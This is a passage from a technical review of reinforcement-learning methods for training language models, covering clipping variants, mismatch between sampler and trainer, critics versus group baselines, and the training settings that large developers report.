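DeepSeek's developers went much further and set ε to 10 in the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1. They warn that a low value cuts off the gradient for many tokens and makes the model worse, while a high value can make training unstable. Taken literally, ε = 10 lets a token become 11 times as probable in one round. The lower bound becomes 1 − 10 = −9, which a probability ratio can't reach, so clipping never limits how far a round can lower the probability of tokens in wrong answers.

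However, the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* uses the probability of the whole response. If the code does the same, the limit is much tighter than it looks, because a 1,000-token response reaches a ratio of 11 when its tokens become only 0.24% more probable on average. The warning about losing the gradients of many tokens is consistent with either reading. An ε of 10 therefore isn't good evidence that clipping can be nearly disabled.

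### Replacements for hard clipping

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, argues that clipping hindered training on words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck". These words often begin a change of direction in the model's reasoning, but they were rare in the base model. Their probability ratios jumped after the first update on a batch, and clipping then excluded them from later updates on that batch. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates per batch and found that DAPO's higher clipping bound didn't help enough.

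Its replacement, Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization (CISPO), limits the weight without dropping the token. The gradient for each token is

clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) Aₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ),

with the clipped ratio treated as a constant. If a token in a correct answer has risen from 0.01 to 0.02, PPO ignores it for the rest of the batch, while CISPO keeps raising its probability at the maximum weight. MiniMax set no effective lower bound, so the weight of a token in a wrong answer shrinks toward zero as the token becomes rare. CISPO also has no critic and no KL penalty, which leaves the capped weight as the only remnant of PPO's safeguards.

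On Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many steps. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues that found CISPO had the best final performance among recent algorithms, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that MiniMax kept using it. But CISPO didn't make training stable by itself. When MiniMax raised the length limit, the later parts of long responses became garbled. Wrong answers had grown longer faster than correct ones, so negative gradients accumulated near the end. Among other fixes, MiniMax lowered the cap on the weights and stopped generation after 3,000 consecutive tokens with probabilities above 0.99.

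Qwen, the team behind the Qwen models, moved the ratio from the token to the response. Their Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) uses the geometric mean of the token ratios,

s = (ρ₁ ρ₂ … ρ_T)^(1/T),

in PPO's clipped objective, where T is the number of tokens. Every token in the response gets the same weight, and clipping either keeps the whole response or drops all of it. One extreme token hardly matters. If a single token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 10 and the rest have a ratio of 1, then s is 1.002. The price is that s isn't the exact importance weight, which would be the product without the root. *HISPO* (2026) also objects that a single weight can't distinguish between parts of a long chain of reasoning.

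Qwen developed GSPO for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. A small update can change which subnetworks a token uses and so change its probability abruptly. With GRPO, Qwen had to record the old routing and replay it during training, but GSPO made this unnecessary. Lambert notes that CISPO also came from a developer of large mixture-of-experts models, where token ratios are especially noisy.

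GSPO clipped about 100 times as large a share of tokens as GRPO and still learned more efficiently, so clipping probably doesn't hurt simply by wasting data. GRPO's clipping may instead hurt because it selectively removes rare tokens, while GSPO drops rare and common ones together.

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), from Le Roux and colleagues, treats right and wrong answers differently. A response with a positive reward always has a weight of 1. A response with a negative reward has the weight

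min( π(y) / μ(y), 1 ),

which falls to zero as the policy stops producing it. This removes the runaway push against wrong answers. Correct answers keep their full weight even if the policy now finds them improbable, so training can recover them.

The researchers tested TOPR with Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics. They sampled 16 solutions per problem from the starting model and trained on them for one pass without collecting new data, using no KL penalty or baseline. Uncorrected REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed into mostly unusable output, PPO barely improved, and TOPR kept improving. Training on correct answers alone was stable but ended well below TOPR. The comparison may be unfair to PPO, because the researchers define its ratio over the whole response, and that ratio leaves the clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 very quickly.

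Clipping-Free Policy Optimization (CFPO) replaces the cutoff with a quadratic penalty:

ρₜ Aₜ − (|Aₜ| / 2ε) (ρₜ − 1)².

For a positive advantage, the derivative with respect to ρₜ is Aₜ(1 − (ρₜ − 1)/ε). With ε = 0.2, it equals Aₜ at a ratio of 1, half of Aₜ at 1.1 and zero at 1.2. Above 1.2 it is negative, so the penalty pulls the token's probability back down. Despite its name, CFPO therefore enforces the same limit as PPO, and more strictly. The token with probability 0.01 still has a target of 0.012.

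Çağatan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and no KL penalty, and varied the number of passes over each batch. Among the base models, GRPO collapsed at eight passes with the two smaller sizes, while the largest lasted until 16. CFPO collapsed at 16 passes with two of the three sizes and did not collapse with the third. Accuracy was similar where both methods were stable, although CFPO did worse on grade-school mathematics with two of the models.

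They also trained Llama3-8B with a learned reward model, comparing CFPO with a clipped objective that used RLOO's advantage. The average score on six general benchmarks was 60.3 before training, 53.1 with clipping and 57.7 with CFPO. Removing the KL penalty lowered the clipped model's score to 50.5 and CFPO's to 57.2. This suggests that a KL penalty matters less when something else already keeps the updates small, but nearly all of the clipped model's further drop came from a single benchmark.

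The table compares the methods on a one-token response, so that the token and response ratios are the same. Each entry is the number that multiplies ∇ log π, with ε = 0.2 where a method needs a bound. When the ratio is 1, every entry equals the advantage.

| Method | Advantage 1, ratio 0.5 | Advantage 1, ratio 2 | Advantage −1, ratio 0.5 | Advantage −1, ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no correction | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
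| Plain importance weight | 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −2 |
| PPO and GSPO | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| CISPO | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| TOPR | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| CFPO | 1.75 | −8 | 0.75 | −12 |

The last column shows that when a token in a wrong answer has become more probable, PPO lets its weight grow with the ratio, without a cap. CISPO and TOPR cap this weight, while CFPO responds very strongly to any ratio far from 1.

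### When the sampling and training software disagree

The ratio can also be far from 1 when the policy hasn't been updated since it generated the text. Most systems generate text with one program, built for speed, and train with another. The two programs do the same calculations in different orders, which changes the rounding, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The training data therefore comes from a slightly different policy than the one being trained, even with one update per fresh batch.

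In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines found that a model's output can depend on how many other requests the server is handling, because the batch size changes the order in which numbers are added. They asked one model the same question 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations to use a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In their speed test, the fixed order took 42 seconds instead of 26.

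They then ran reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with and without software that made the sampler and trainer agree exactly. With ordinary software and no correction, the reward collapsed partway through training. Adding importance weights prevented the collapse and kept the divergence between sampler and trainer near 0.001, with occasional spikes. With matched software, the divergence was exactly zero and training was also smooth without the weights.

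*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) repeats the test with plain REINFORCE, making a single update per batch. With ordinary sampling software, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters improved until step 280, then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score from 0.293 to 0.067. With the paper's matched sampler, VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score 0.534. Only the software differed between the runs, so this is strong evidence that rounding differences can ruin a run. The average difference is tiny, but a few tokens in a batch can differ by nearly 1 in log-probability, or a factor of nearly 2.7 in probability.

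Clipping may not catch a mismatch between the sampler's probabilities and the trainer's. Many trainers recompute the old probabilities with the training software, so the ratio starts at exactly 1 however large the mismatch is. In the VeXact study's GRPO runs, the reward eventually fell close to zero with this setup but stayed around 0.93 when the sampling and training software matched.

Using the sampler's probabilities in the ratio worked better, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. The updates improved the model as the trainer's software computed it, but the improvement didn't always carry over to the sampler. In a short test, 17.3% of tokens changed probability in the opposite direction to their advantage after an update, compared with none under VeXact. A combination of existing corrections stayed close to the matched run, so exact agreement between trainer and sampler isn't the only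 solution.

A small change is sometimes enough to fix the mismatch between sampling and training probabilities. MiniMax found that this mismatch kept the reward from rising, and traced it to the model's output layer. Computing that layer at higher precision raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from about 0.9 to 0.99, and the reward then increased.

If a trainer uses capped weights instead, a single cap for all tokens is a poor fit. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the mismatch behaves like a shift in a token's log-odds, and that the size of this shift depends much less on the token's probability than the ratio does. A shift of d changes a token with probability p by the ratio

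eᵈ / (1 − p + p eᵈ).

A shift of d = 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.64 for a token with probability 0.01, 1.24 at 0.5 and 1.004 at 0.99. A fixed cap of 1.2 on the ratio would therefore reduce the weight of the token at 0.01 for an ordinary error, but would never apply to the token at 0.99, however large the error. The paper caps the shift instead, which gave the best average over five benchmarks on three mixture-of-experts models.

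*Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes that rounding is the root of the problem. It argues that the mismatch grows during training along with gradient noise, and that lowering the learning rate when responses suddenly get longer controls both. This schedule reached a higher peak score than standard importance weighting. The two accounts are compatible, since the VeXact runs show that the collapse doesn't happen without a mismatch, and a lower learning rate may stop a small mismatch from growing large.

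### Whether clipping explains gains from random rewards

Besides limiting updates, clipping may reinforce a model's existing habits. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen's mathematics models improved substantially on MATH500 when the reward was a coin flip. Such a reward is unrelated to whether an answer is right, so its gradient is zero on average. They attributed the gain to the upper clipping bound, which allows larger absolute increases in probability for tokens that are already likely. If the model's habits are good, reinforcing them could raise its score.

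Others doubt this. Wu and colleagues found signs that the Qwen models had seen the test problems during pretraining, so training with random rewards may just bring out memorized answers. Oertell and colleagues found that random rewards don't reliably help and sometimes hurt, and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject parts of each explanation. They derive limits on the bias from clipping and conclude that this bias is too weak to teach the model anything useful. Clipping reduced entropy, even under random rewards, but lower entropy alone didn't improve accuracy. They also saw gains in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen's mathematics models can't explain.

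The claim about entropy has the best support, because it agrees with what happened when *DAPO* loosened the upper clipping bound. The cause of the accuracy gains is still unsettled, so a gain of a few points on MATH500 with a Qwen model is weak evidence that one clipping rule improves reasoning more than another.

### Clipping or correction

Yao and colleagues come closest to settling which part of PPO's objective matters with stale data. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics with no KL penalty, and made the data stale by delaying the exchange of model weights between trainer and sampler. GRPO performed almost identically when they removed the division by the standard deviation, and when they also removed the factor ρₜ but kept the clipping mask. REINFORCE with neither ρₜ nor clipping collapsed.

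They explain why the weights may be dispensable. Suppose the next policy should maximize the reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the current policy πₜ. At the optimum, R(y) − τ log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) is the same for every response. A trainer can penalize squared differences in this quantity between pairs of sampled responses. One gradient step from πₜ, where the logarithms are zero, is then proportional to

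Σᵢ (Rᵢ − mean) ∇ log π(yᵢ),

which is REINFORCE with a group baseline. Nothing in the derivation depends on which policy wrote the responses. It does assume that they cover the important options and that the policy doesn't move too far, and clipping helps with the second condition.

Clipping bounds can be far wider than usual. Allowing ratios from 0.4 to 3 made learning faster, and it remained stable except when all the data came from the initial model.

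Le Roux and colleagues tested the reverse case, importance weights without clipping. Under normal settings, the unclipped weights did as well as TOPR, but the gradients kept growing and only a separate limit on their total size restrained them. When they loosened that limit and raised the share of wrong answers to 60%, the unclipped weights left the model worse than before training, while TOPR still improved it.

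A trainer with stale data needs a limit on how much old responses can change the policy, especially wrong ones. Hard clipping at 0.2 is one such limit, but a wider mask or a capped weight can take its place. Clipping isn't sufficient either, since GRPO collapsed in most of Çağatan's runs when the trainer reused each batch eight times. CANOPY's 17-point drop from splitting each batch into two updates may be another sign that even slightly old data hurts performance.

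With one update per batch, the case for removing clipping is sound if the sampler and trainer compute nearly the same probabilities. Otherwise, the trainer should either match the sampler's software or correct its updates using the probabilities the sampler actually used.

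## Whether a group average can replace a critic

A group average requires extra attempts at each prompt and gives every token the same baseline. A critic needs only one attempt per prompt and can give each token its own baseline, but storing and training it takes extra memory and compute, and its predictions may be wrong.

A short calculation shows how wrong they can be. Suppose rewards are 1 or 0 and λ = 1. Let v be the true chance of success given the text so far, and p the success rate on the prompt, which is the average of v over attempts. If the baseline is exactly p, the average squared advantage, which determines the noise, is

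p(1 − p) = E[v(1 − v)] + E[(v − p)²].

The first term on the right comes from what is still undecided, and the second from what the text so far has settled. A perfect critic removes the second term, but a critic that predicts V adds an error of E[(V − v)²], so it reduces noise only if that error is smaller than E[(v − p)²]. For example, if p is 0.5 and halfway through a response half the attempts have a 90% chance of success and the other half 10%, the critic can be off by almost 0.4 and still reduce noise. At the first token, v equals p in every attempt, so even a perfect critic is no better than using p.

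The group average also has errors. With n attempts at a prompt that the model solves with probability p, RLOO's baseline has an average squared error of p(1 − p)/(n − 1). At p = 0.5, the typical error is 0.29 with 4 attempts, 0.13 with 16 and 0.06 with 64. A critic with a typical error of 0.13 on such a prompt is therefore as accurate at the first token as a group of 16.

### Credit within a response

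Giving every token the same advantage seems like a serious error, since most tokens in a wrong answer may be fine. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) calls it a fundamental failure of credit assignment. The paper reports training a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with groups of 2, 4 or 8 responses. At every group size, the gradient matrix had an effective rank of about 2, meaning that nearly all of it lay in two directions.

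*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves that in large groups, GRPO gives each token the same expected credit as an actor-critic method, apart from the division by the standard deviation. The proof leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. A token that doesn't affect the outcome appears equally often in right and wrong answers, so over many attempts the updates that raise its probability cancel those that lower it.

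Giving every token equal credit adds noise, which grows with the length of the response. Suppose a single choice in a 1,000-token response decides the outcome. With a perfect critic and λ = 0, only that token has a nonzero advantage. If a group average replaces the critic, the other 999 tokens also get random updates of about the same size, and training may need about 1,000 times as many attempts to get an equally clear signal.

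Real critics judge partial responses poorly. *SPPO* (2026) plots the predictions of a critic trained with a context of 8,192 tokens and finds that it distinguishes correct from incorrect responses only near the end of the response. *OPPO* (2026) cites an earlier study, VinePPO, in which PPO's critic barely beat a random baseline on long reasoning. A critic that is uninformative for most of a response can't identify which step went wrong.

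### Why early critics failed on long reasoning

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics using PPO with clipping and no KL penalty. With the usual settings, responses became much shorter as soon as training began, and the model scored 5.6% on AIME problems, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. They traced the failure to two common RLHF practices.

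The first habit was to start the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses, and it tends to score unfinished ones lower the more text is missing. As a critic, it therefore predicts a higher reward as the response gets longer, however good or bad the reasoning is. If the prediction rises by 0.001 per token and λ = 0.95, each token far from the end gets a spurious advantage of about 0.001/(1 − 0.95) = 0.02. With 400 tokens to go, the surprise that contains the actual reward has a weight of about one billionth, so the outcome can't correct the error. Yuan and colleagues found that early tokens had larger advantages than late ones, and they attribute the shorter responses to this.

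The second habit was to train the critic with λ = 0.95 as well. The critic's target at each position then comes mostly from its own predictions at slightly later positions, and the reward has little effect on the targets at early positions.

Their method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), repairs each fault separately:

1. Before reinforcement learning begins, the trainer freezes the policy, samples responses from it, and trains the critic to predict their actual final rewards. This continues until the critic's error levels off. In their test, 100 steps of this pretraining worked better than 50 or 150.
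2. During reinforcement learning, the critic keeps learning from actual final rewards (λ = 1), while the policy's advantages use a lower λ to reduce noise.

VC-PPO scored 41.9% on AIME with a limit of 8,000 tokens. With 16,000 tokens it scored 48.8%, compared with 38.9% for GRPO. It was no better than GRPO on graduate-level science questions (48.8% against 49.4%) and about equal on programming.

An inaccurate critic biases the policy's advantages unless the policy's λ is 1, although Yuan and colleagues say that no critic adds bias. VC-PPO sets this λ below 1, so its second repair depends on the first to make the critic accurate.

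Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, added a λ that depends on the length l of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl).

A fixed λ of 0.95 gives a horizon of about 20 tokens, however long the response is. The new formula sets the horizon to αl tokens, where l is the response length. With the paper's setting of α = 0.05, that is 50 tokens for a 1,000-token response and 500 for a 10,000-token one.

The full method makes seven changes to PPO. It keeps the critic and clipping, and its loss has no KL term. The table shows the AIME 2024 score of Qwen2.5-32B when the team left out one change at a time:

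| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| PPO with the usual settings | 5 |
| Full method | 60 |
| Without critic pretraining | 11 |
| Without separate λ for critic and policy | 33 |
| Without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Without the wider upper clipping bound | 46 |
| Without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| Without an imitation loss on correct answers | 54 |
| One response per prompt instead of 16 | 55 |

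DAPO, which has no critic, scored 50 from the same base model. Six points of the ten-point difference came from the imitation loss, which DAPO could also use. The remaining four are a fairer estimate of what the critic added than the full ten, which Yue and colleagues present as evidence for critics. A critic can also be combined with a group of attempts. In the last row, comparing several attempts at one prompt added five points even with a good critic.

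### Open-Reasoner-Zero's critic

In Open-Reasoner-Zero, Hu and colleagues avoided both faults without pretraining the critic. They started it from the base model with a random output layer, rather than from a reward model, and set λ = 1 for both the critic and the policy. They also updated the critic 12 times for each policy update.

They then compared PPO with ordinary GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter model. The GRPO run became unstable at around step 240. Its reward collapsed, and nearly all of its responses turned into repetition that ran to the length limit. PPO remained stable throughout. Its critic predicted lower rewards for text that had begun to repeat itself. Over most of training, PPO's advantages for repetitive tokens were also more negative than GRPO's would have been for the same tokens.

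Hu and colleagues show clearly that the critic stabilizes training, but their explanation, that it identifies repetition, is incomplete. With λ = 1 and a failed answer, the advantage is 0 − V(sₜ), where V(sₜ) is the critic's prediction, so a lower prediction makes the penalty smaller. The harshest penalties go to the tokens just before the prediction falls, which may discourage repetition from starting. PPO's more negative average advantage for repetitive text could have other causes. Unlike GRPO, PPO penalizes repetition even when every response to a prompt fails, and the PPO figures are also normalized over the whole batch, which changes their scale.

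Hu and colleagues got their best results with λ = 1, whereas Yuan and colleagues scored 29.4% with λ = 1 for the policy and 41.9% with λ = 0.99. Batch size may explain the difference. Open-Reasoner-Zero averages over 8,192 responses in each policy update, which removes much of the noise that a lower λ is meant to reduce. *VAPO*, from the same group as VC-PPO, used 512 responses per update.

### Critics with one response per prompt

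Open-Reasoner-Zero still sampled 64 responses per prompt, so its critic did not reduce sampling. Two methods from 2026 sample only one response per prompt. Qi and colleagues developed the first, Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO), on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already sometimes solve. A sound method should bring the reward on such a small set close to 100%, so a failure suggests a fault in the optimization.

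Ordinary PPO failed this test even with λ = 1. The clipping rule was the cause, since limiting the absolute change in a token's probability instead of the probability ratio made training stable. Some of the instability attributed to critics may therefore come from clipping. Lowering λ to 0.99 made training unstable again, and the paper uses that setting to look for faults in the critic itself.

One of the three faults they found was that the critic's output was unbounded, so it sometimes predicted rewards outside the possible range of 0 to 1. They fixed this by passing the output through an arctangent function. Another was that the critic's training target included the critic's own earlier predictions, so they replaced the target with the actual reward, as in VC-PPO. This fault is easy to miss because a critic can match a target made largely of its own predictions almost perfectly and still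 be wrong about the outcome.

The third fault was the common practice of dividing advantages by their standard deviation over the batch, which Qi and colleagues stopped doing. Suppose the policy succeeds 99% of the time and the critic correctly predicts 0.99. A success then has an advantage of 0.01 and a failure has −0.99. Division turns these into 0.1 and −9.95, so the updates stay large even when there is almost nothing left to learn.

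BPCO also uses *VAPO*'s length-dependent λ, with α = 0.4. The trainer can optionally give the reference answer to the critic, but never to the policy. This is legitimate because the critic is needed only during training. Giving the critic the answer sped up learning on a large set of problems, but on the small set the model's score on new problems peaked earlier and then declined.

Qi and colleagues compared BPCO with Dr. GRPO, a critic-free method that uses 16 responses per prompt. Both used the same clipping rule and number of responses per step. BPCO did better with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 problems and with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger mixture-of-experts model. The two methods did about equally well with the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. On open-ended prompts graded against a rubric, BPCO learned faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up.

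Because the total number of responses was the same, taking one response per prompt let each batch cover 16 times as many different problems. That is useful with 40,000 problems, but it would help little with only 90 training tasks, as for the agent that Pu and colleagues trained on AppWorld.

The second method is for training agents asynchronously. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that a group can't enter training until its slowest attempt has finished. If one attempt in ten is very slow, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one slow attempt, and the other attempts go stale while they wait. With a critic, each attempt can enter training as soon as it ends.

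Their method, SAO, has no KL term in its objective. It drops any token whose policy ratio is outside a set range, whatever the sign of its advantage, and calculates the ratio from the probabilities that the sampler recorded. The other changes are to the critic:

- It gets extensive pretraining and then two updates for every policy update.
- Its attention layers stay frozen, because they were the source of very large gradients.
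- When a tool returns text, the advantage calculation goes straight from the model's last token before that text to its first token after it. The policy didn't write the tool's output, so predictions in the middle of it only add noise.

Hou and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. GRPO in its usual form collapsed after about 160 steps, so the informative comparison is with a GRPO run that used the same rule for dropping tokens:

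| Benchmark | GRPO with the same rule | SAO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 27.0 | 29.8 |

(The first four are mathematics with a Python tool. The last consists of real software issues, which the agent may spend up to 300 turns on.)

The lead in mathematics is consistent, at about four points, but it appeared only after roughly 400 steps. The lead on software is 14 of 500 issues and could be due to chance.

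SAO's batches contained 128 different prompts and GRPO's only 16, so the gain could have come from the variety of prompts rather than the critic. An ablation by Hou and colleagues makes this unlikely. They kept one attempt per prompt but replaced the critic with the average of the last eight rewards on that prompt. Accuracy on AIME 2025 ended at 79.8%, slightly below the model's 80.4% before reinforcement learning.

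How the critic is trained also affects the results. Updating it only once per policy update lowered the BeyondAIME score from 74.8% to 69.8%, and training all of its layers lowered the AIME 2025 score from 97.3% to 90.6%.

These recipes also rely on the critic's intermediate predictions to very different degrees. With the length-dependent λ, the final surprise has a weight of about e^(−1/α) in the first token's advantage:

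| Method | α | λ for a 10,000-token response | Weight of the final surprise at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAPO | 0.05 | 0.998 | 0.000000002 |
| BPCO | 0.4 | 0.99975 | 8% |
| SAO | 1.5 | 0.99993 | 51% |

The 2026 methods have better critics but rely less on their intermediate predictions. They use the critic more as a baseline for each position, and errors in a baseline can't bias the gradient.

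### The bias from the standard deviation

A group average has a fault of its own when the trainer also divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. Suppose one of n attempts succeeds. The mean reward is 1/n and the variance is (1/n)(1 − 1/n) = (n − 1)/n², so the standard deviation is √(n − 1)/n. The advantage of the success is therefore

(1 − 1/n) / (√(n − 1)/n) = (n − 1)/√(n − 1) = √(n − 1),

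and each failure gets −1/√(n − 1). This uses the form of the standard deviation that divides by n, as *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) writes it. In a group of 8, for example, a lone success has an advantage of 2.6.

For rewards of 0 and 1, the division doesn't change the expected direction of the gradient on any single prompt. It changes how much each prompt counts. If K is the number of successes in the group, GRPO's expected gradient on a prompt is the true gradient multiplied by

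E[√(K(n − K))] / (n p(1 − p)).

With groups of 64, this factor is about 2.0 for a prompt with a 50% success rate and 6.7 for one with a 1% success rate. With groups of 8, the factors are 1.9 and 2.6. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to hard prompts and equally to nearly mastered ones. In the limit of large groups, it maximizes the average of 2 arcsin(√p), where p is a prompt's success rate, instead of the average of p.

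Dr. GRPO (Zichen Liu et al., 2025) leaves out the division and uses Rᵢ − mean as the advantage. Its expected gradient is exactly (n − 1)/n times the true gradient on every prompt, so no prompt gets extra weight. In practice the choice often matters little. Xiong et al. and Yao et al. both removed the division and saw hardly any difference. Someone training with sparse rewards might even want the extra weight that the division gives to rare successes, though not the equal weight it gives to rare failures.

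### Improving the baseline without a critic

*REINFORCE++* normalizes over the whole batch. Its simplest version takes one response per prompt, subtracts the batch's average reward and divides by the batch's standard deviation. It keeps clipping and puts a KL penalty in the reward. With a learned reward model on chat prompts, it scored 46.7, while GRPO with four responses per prompt scored 46.8. Training on this kind of task may need neither a critic nor a group.

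This seems to conflict with SAO's ablation, where the running average failed, but the tasks are very different. A batch average ignores how difficult each prompt is. That does less harm when a reward model gives graded scores to responses of about 800 tokens than when an agent either succeeds or fails after a long session.

For harder tasks, REINFORCE++ first subtracts the group's average, as Lite PPO does. The paper tests this by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve mathematics problems with Python, using clipping and a KL penalty in the loss. The average score was 24.1%, against 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. This is evidence that ordinary PPO isn't needed for tool use, but the comparison doesn't include VC-PPO or VAPO.

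They also trained on only 30 AIME problems from 2024 to test for overfitting. GRPO solved 95% of the training problems but only 0.4% of the 2025 problems when given 16 attempts at each. Batch-wide normalization solved 71% and 40%, respectively. It still has the problem that Qi and colleagues identified, because the standard deviation of the whole batch also shrinks as the policy masters its tasks.

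Larger groups make the baseline more accurate and, as the AppWorld results showed, more likely to contain both a success and a failure. The gain in accuracy shrinks quickly as groups grow. RLOO's average squared advantage is n/(n − 1) times that of an exact baseline, so going from 8 attempts to 64 reduces it by only about 11%. A larger group also doesn't show which token made an attempt succeed or fail.

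Turn-level grouping estimates the chance of success partway through an attempt without a critic. The trainer restarts the task from an intermediate turn, runs several continuations and averages their rewards, so the environment must allow restarts. Running eight continuations from every turn of a 40-turn task would require about 6,600 turns of generation, 160 times as many as the original attempt. The method would therefore be practical at a few chosen turns at most.

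Redistributing a response's existing credit among its tokens takes less compute. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* keeps GRPO's advantage for the response but gives less weight to tokens with high "counterfactual sensitivity". *OPPO* calculates each token's credit with a Bayesian formula.

Assigning credit more finely seems to help. When Hou and colleagues gave all the tokens in a turn the same advantage, accuracy on BeyondAIME after 400 steps was at most 62.8%, compared with 66.8% when each token had its own. That test used a critic, so it doesn't show that critic-free estimates would be accurate enough to give the same benefit.

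### Task length and the cost of sampling

For responses of up to about 1,000 tokens, the evidence favours leaving out the critic. Ahmadian and colleagues found that relying on the critic's intermediate predictions lowered the reward, and REINFORCE++ did well on chat with one response per prompt and no critic.

For attempts of about 1,000 to 25,000 tokens, a critic and a group average both work. BPCO has a modest advantage over the average of a group of 16 when there are many different problems to train on. But Pu and colleagues' agent learned well from groups of 32 attempts that averaged nearly 11,000 tokens, so a critic isn't necessary at this length. A badly trained critic is much worse than none, as PPO's score of 5 on AIME shows.

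The evidence favours a critic for asynchronous training with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, though it comes mainly from one study of one model. Hou and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not apply to smaller models or shorter tasks. If a task can be attempted only once, as when the feedback comes from a live user, the trainer can't form a group.

The comparisons in *BPCO* and SAO match the number of attempts but leave out the time spent training the critic. If that training adds 30% to the time per attempt, the critic has to reach the same score with 23% fewer attempts to break even. This becomes easier as attempts get longer and the environment gets slower, because waiting for the environment lengthens an attempt but not the critic's training. Smaller critics may also reduce the training time. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses several lightweight critics,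 each trained on a different share of the prompts, and reports gains over classic PPO of more than 6% on a 4-billion-parameter model and about 3% on 8- and 14-billion-parameter models.

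## Which parts large-scale training recipes keep

Most experiments that test one safeguard at a time train small models for a few hundred steps, and their results may not hold for larger models and longer runs. Several developers of large models have published their training settings. Nearly all of them omit the critic and most omit the KL penalty, but each limits or corrects for differences between the policy being trained and the one that generated the responses.

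### What developers report

Z.AI has used different safeguards for different kinds of training. For mathematics, science and code, it trained its GLM-5 model using GRPO with groups of 32, no critic and no KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026) says the company dropped the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement" but reports no comparison run. The objective has clipping bounds of 0.8 and 1.28, but training was entirely on-policy, so clipping had almost no effect. The main safeguard was a filter that drops any token whose probabilities under the training and sampling software differ by more than a factor of two.

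GLM-5 also needed a fix outside the objective. Its attention mechanism attends to only the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions, and the usual fast code for selecting them doesn't always pick the same ones. With that code, performance dropped drastically and entropy fell sharply after a few steps. A slower, deterministic selection routine solved the problem.

Z.AI trained agents asynchronously. It used the group's average reward as the baseline, dropped tokens whose policy ratio fell outside a set range, and discarded attempts that began under too old a version of the model. Z.AI brought back the critic for GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active per token. Hou and colleagues report that its agent training used SAO, their method with one attempt per prompt. Their ablations all use a 30-billion-parameter model, so they don't show how much the critic contributed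 at the larger size.

Z.AI didn't do without an anchor entirely. After reinforcement learning, a final stage restores skills that GLM-5 lost along the way, using checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers. The advantage of each token in this stage is

log( π_teacher(yₜ | sₜ) / π(yₜ | sₜ) ).

The resulting update reduces the KL divergence from the teacher at each token, averaged over the policy's own samples. This is a KL penalty with no task reward, applied after the model has learned new strategies. The prompts come from each teacher's training data, so the penalty applies to the skills it is meant to preserve.

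DeepSeek kept the KL penalty during reinforcement learning and changed its estimator. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies GRPO's k3 term by the policy ratio ρ. On a fresh sample ρ is 1, but its gradient is ∇ log π, so with u = π_ref/π the gradient of the corrected term is

(u − 1 − log u) ∇ log π + (1 − u) ∇ log π = log(π/π_ref) ∇ log π.

The corrected KL term averages to the gradient of the reverse KL, whereas the uncorrected term follows the gradient of the forward KL. The same β therefore sets a different upper limit on the probability of rare strategies before and after the correction. DeepSeek also drops responses with negative advantages once the policy has moved too far from the version that generated them, which stabilized some runs.

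*Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics problems, removed the KL penalty because the policy and a reference model wouldn't both fit in the memory of two H100 GPUs. *Search More, Think Less* (2026), from OPPO's AI agent team, used RLOO to train a search agent because RLOO's advantage estimate is unbiased. It added importance weights for whole responses and left out failures caused by server errors or by reaching the length limit.

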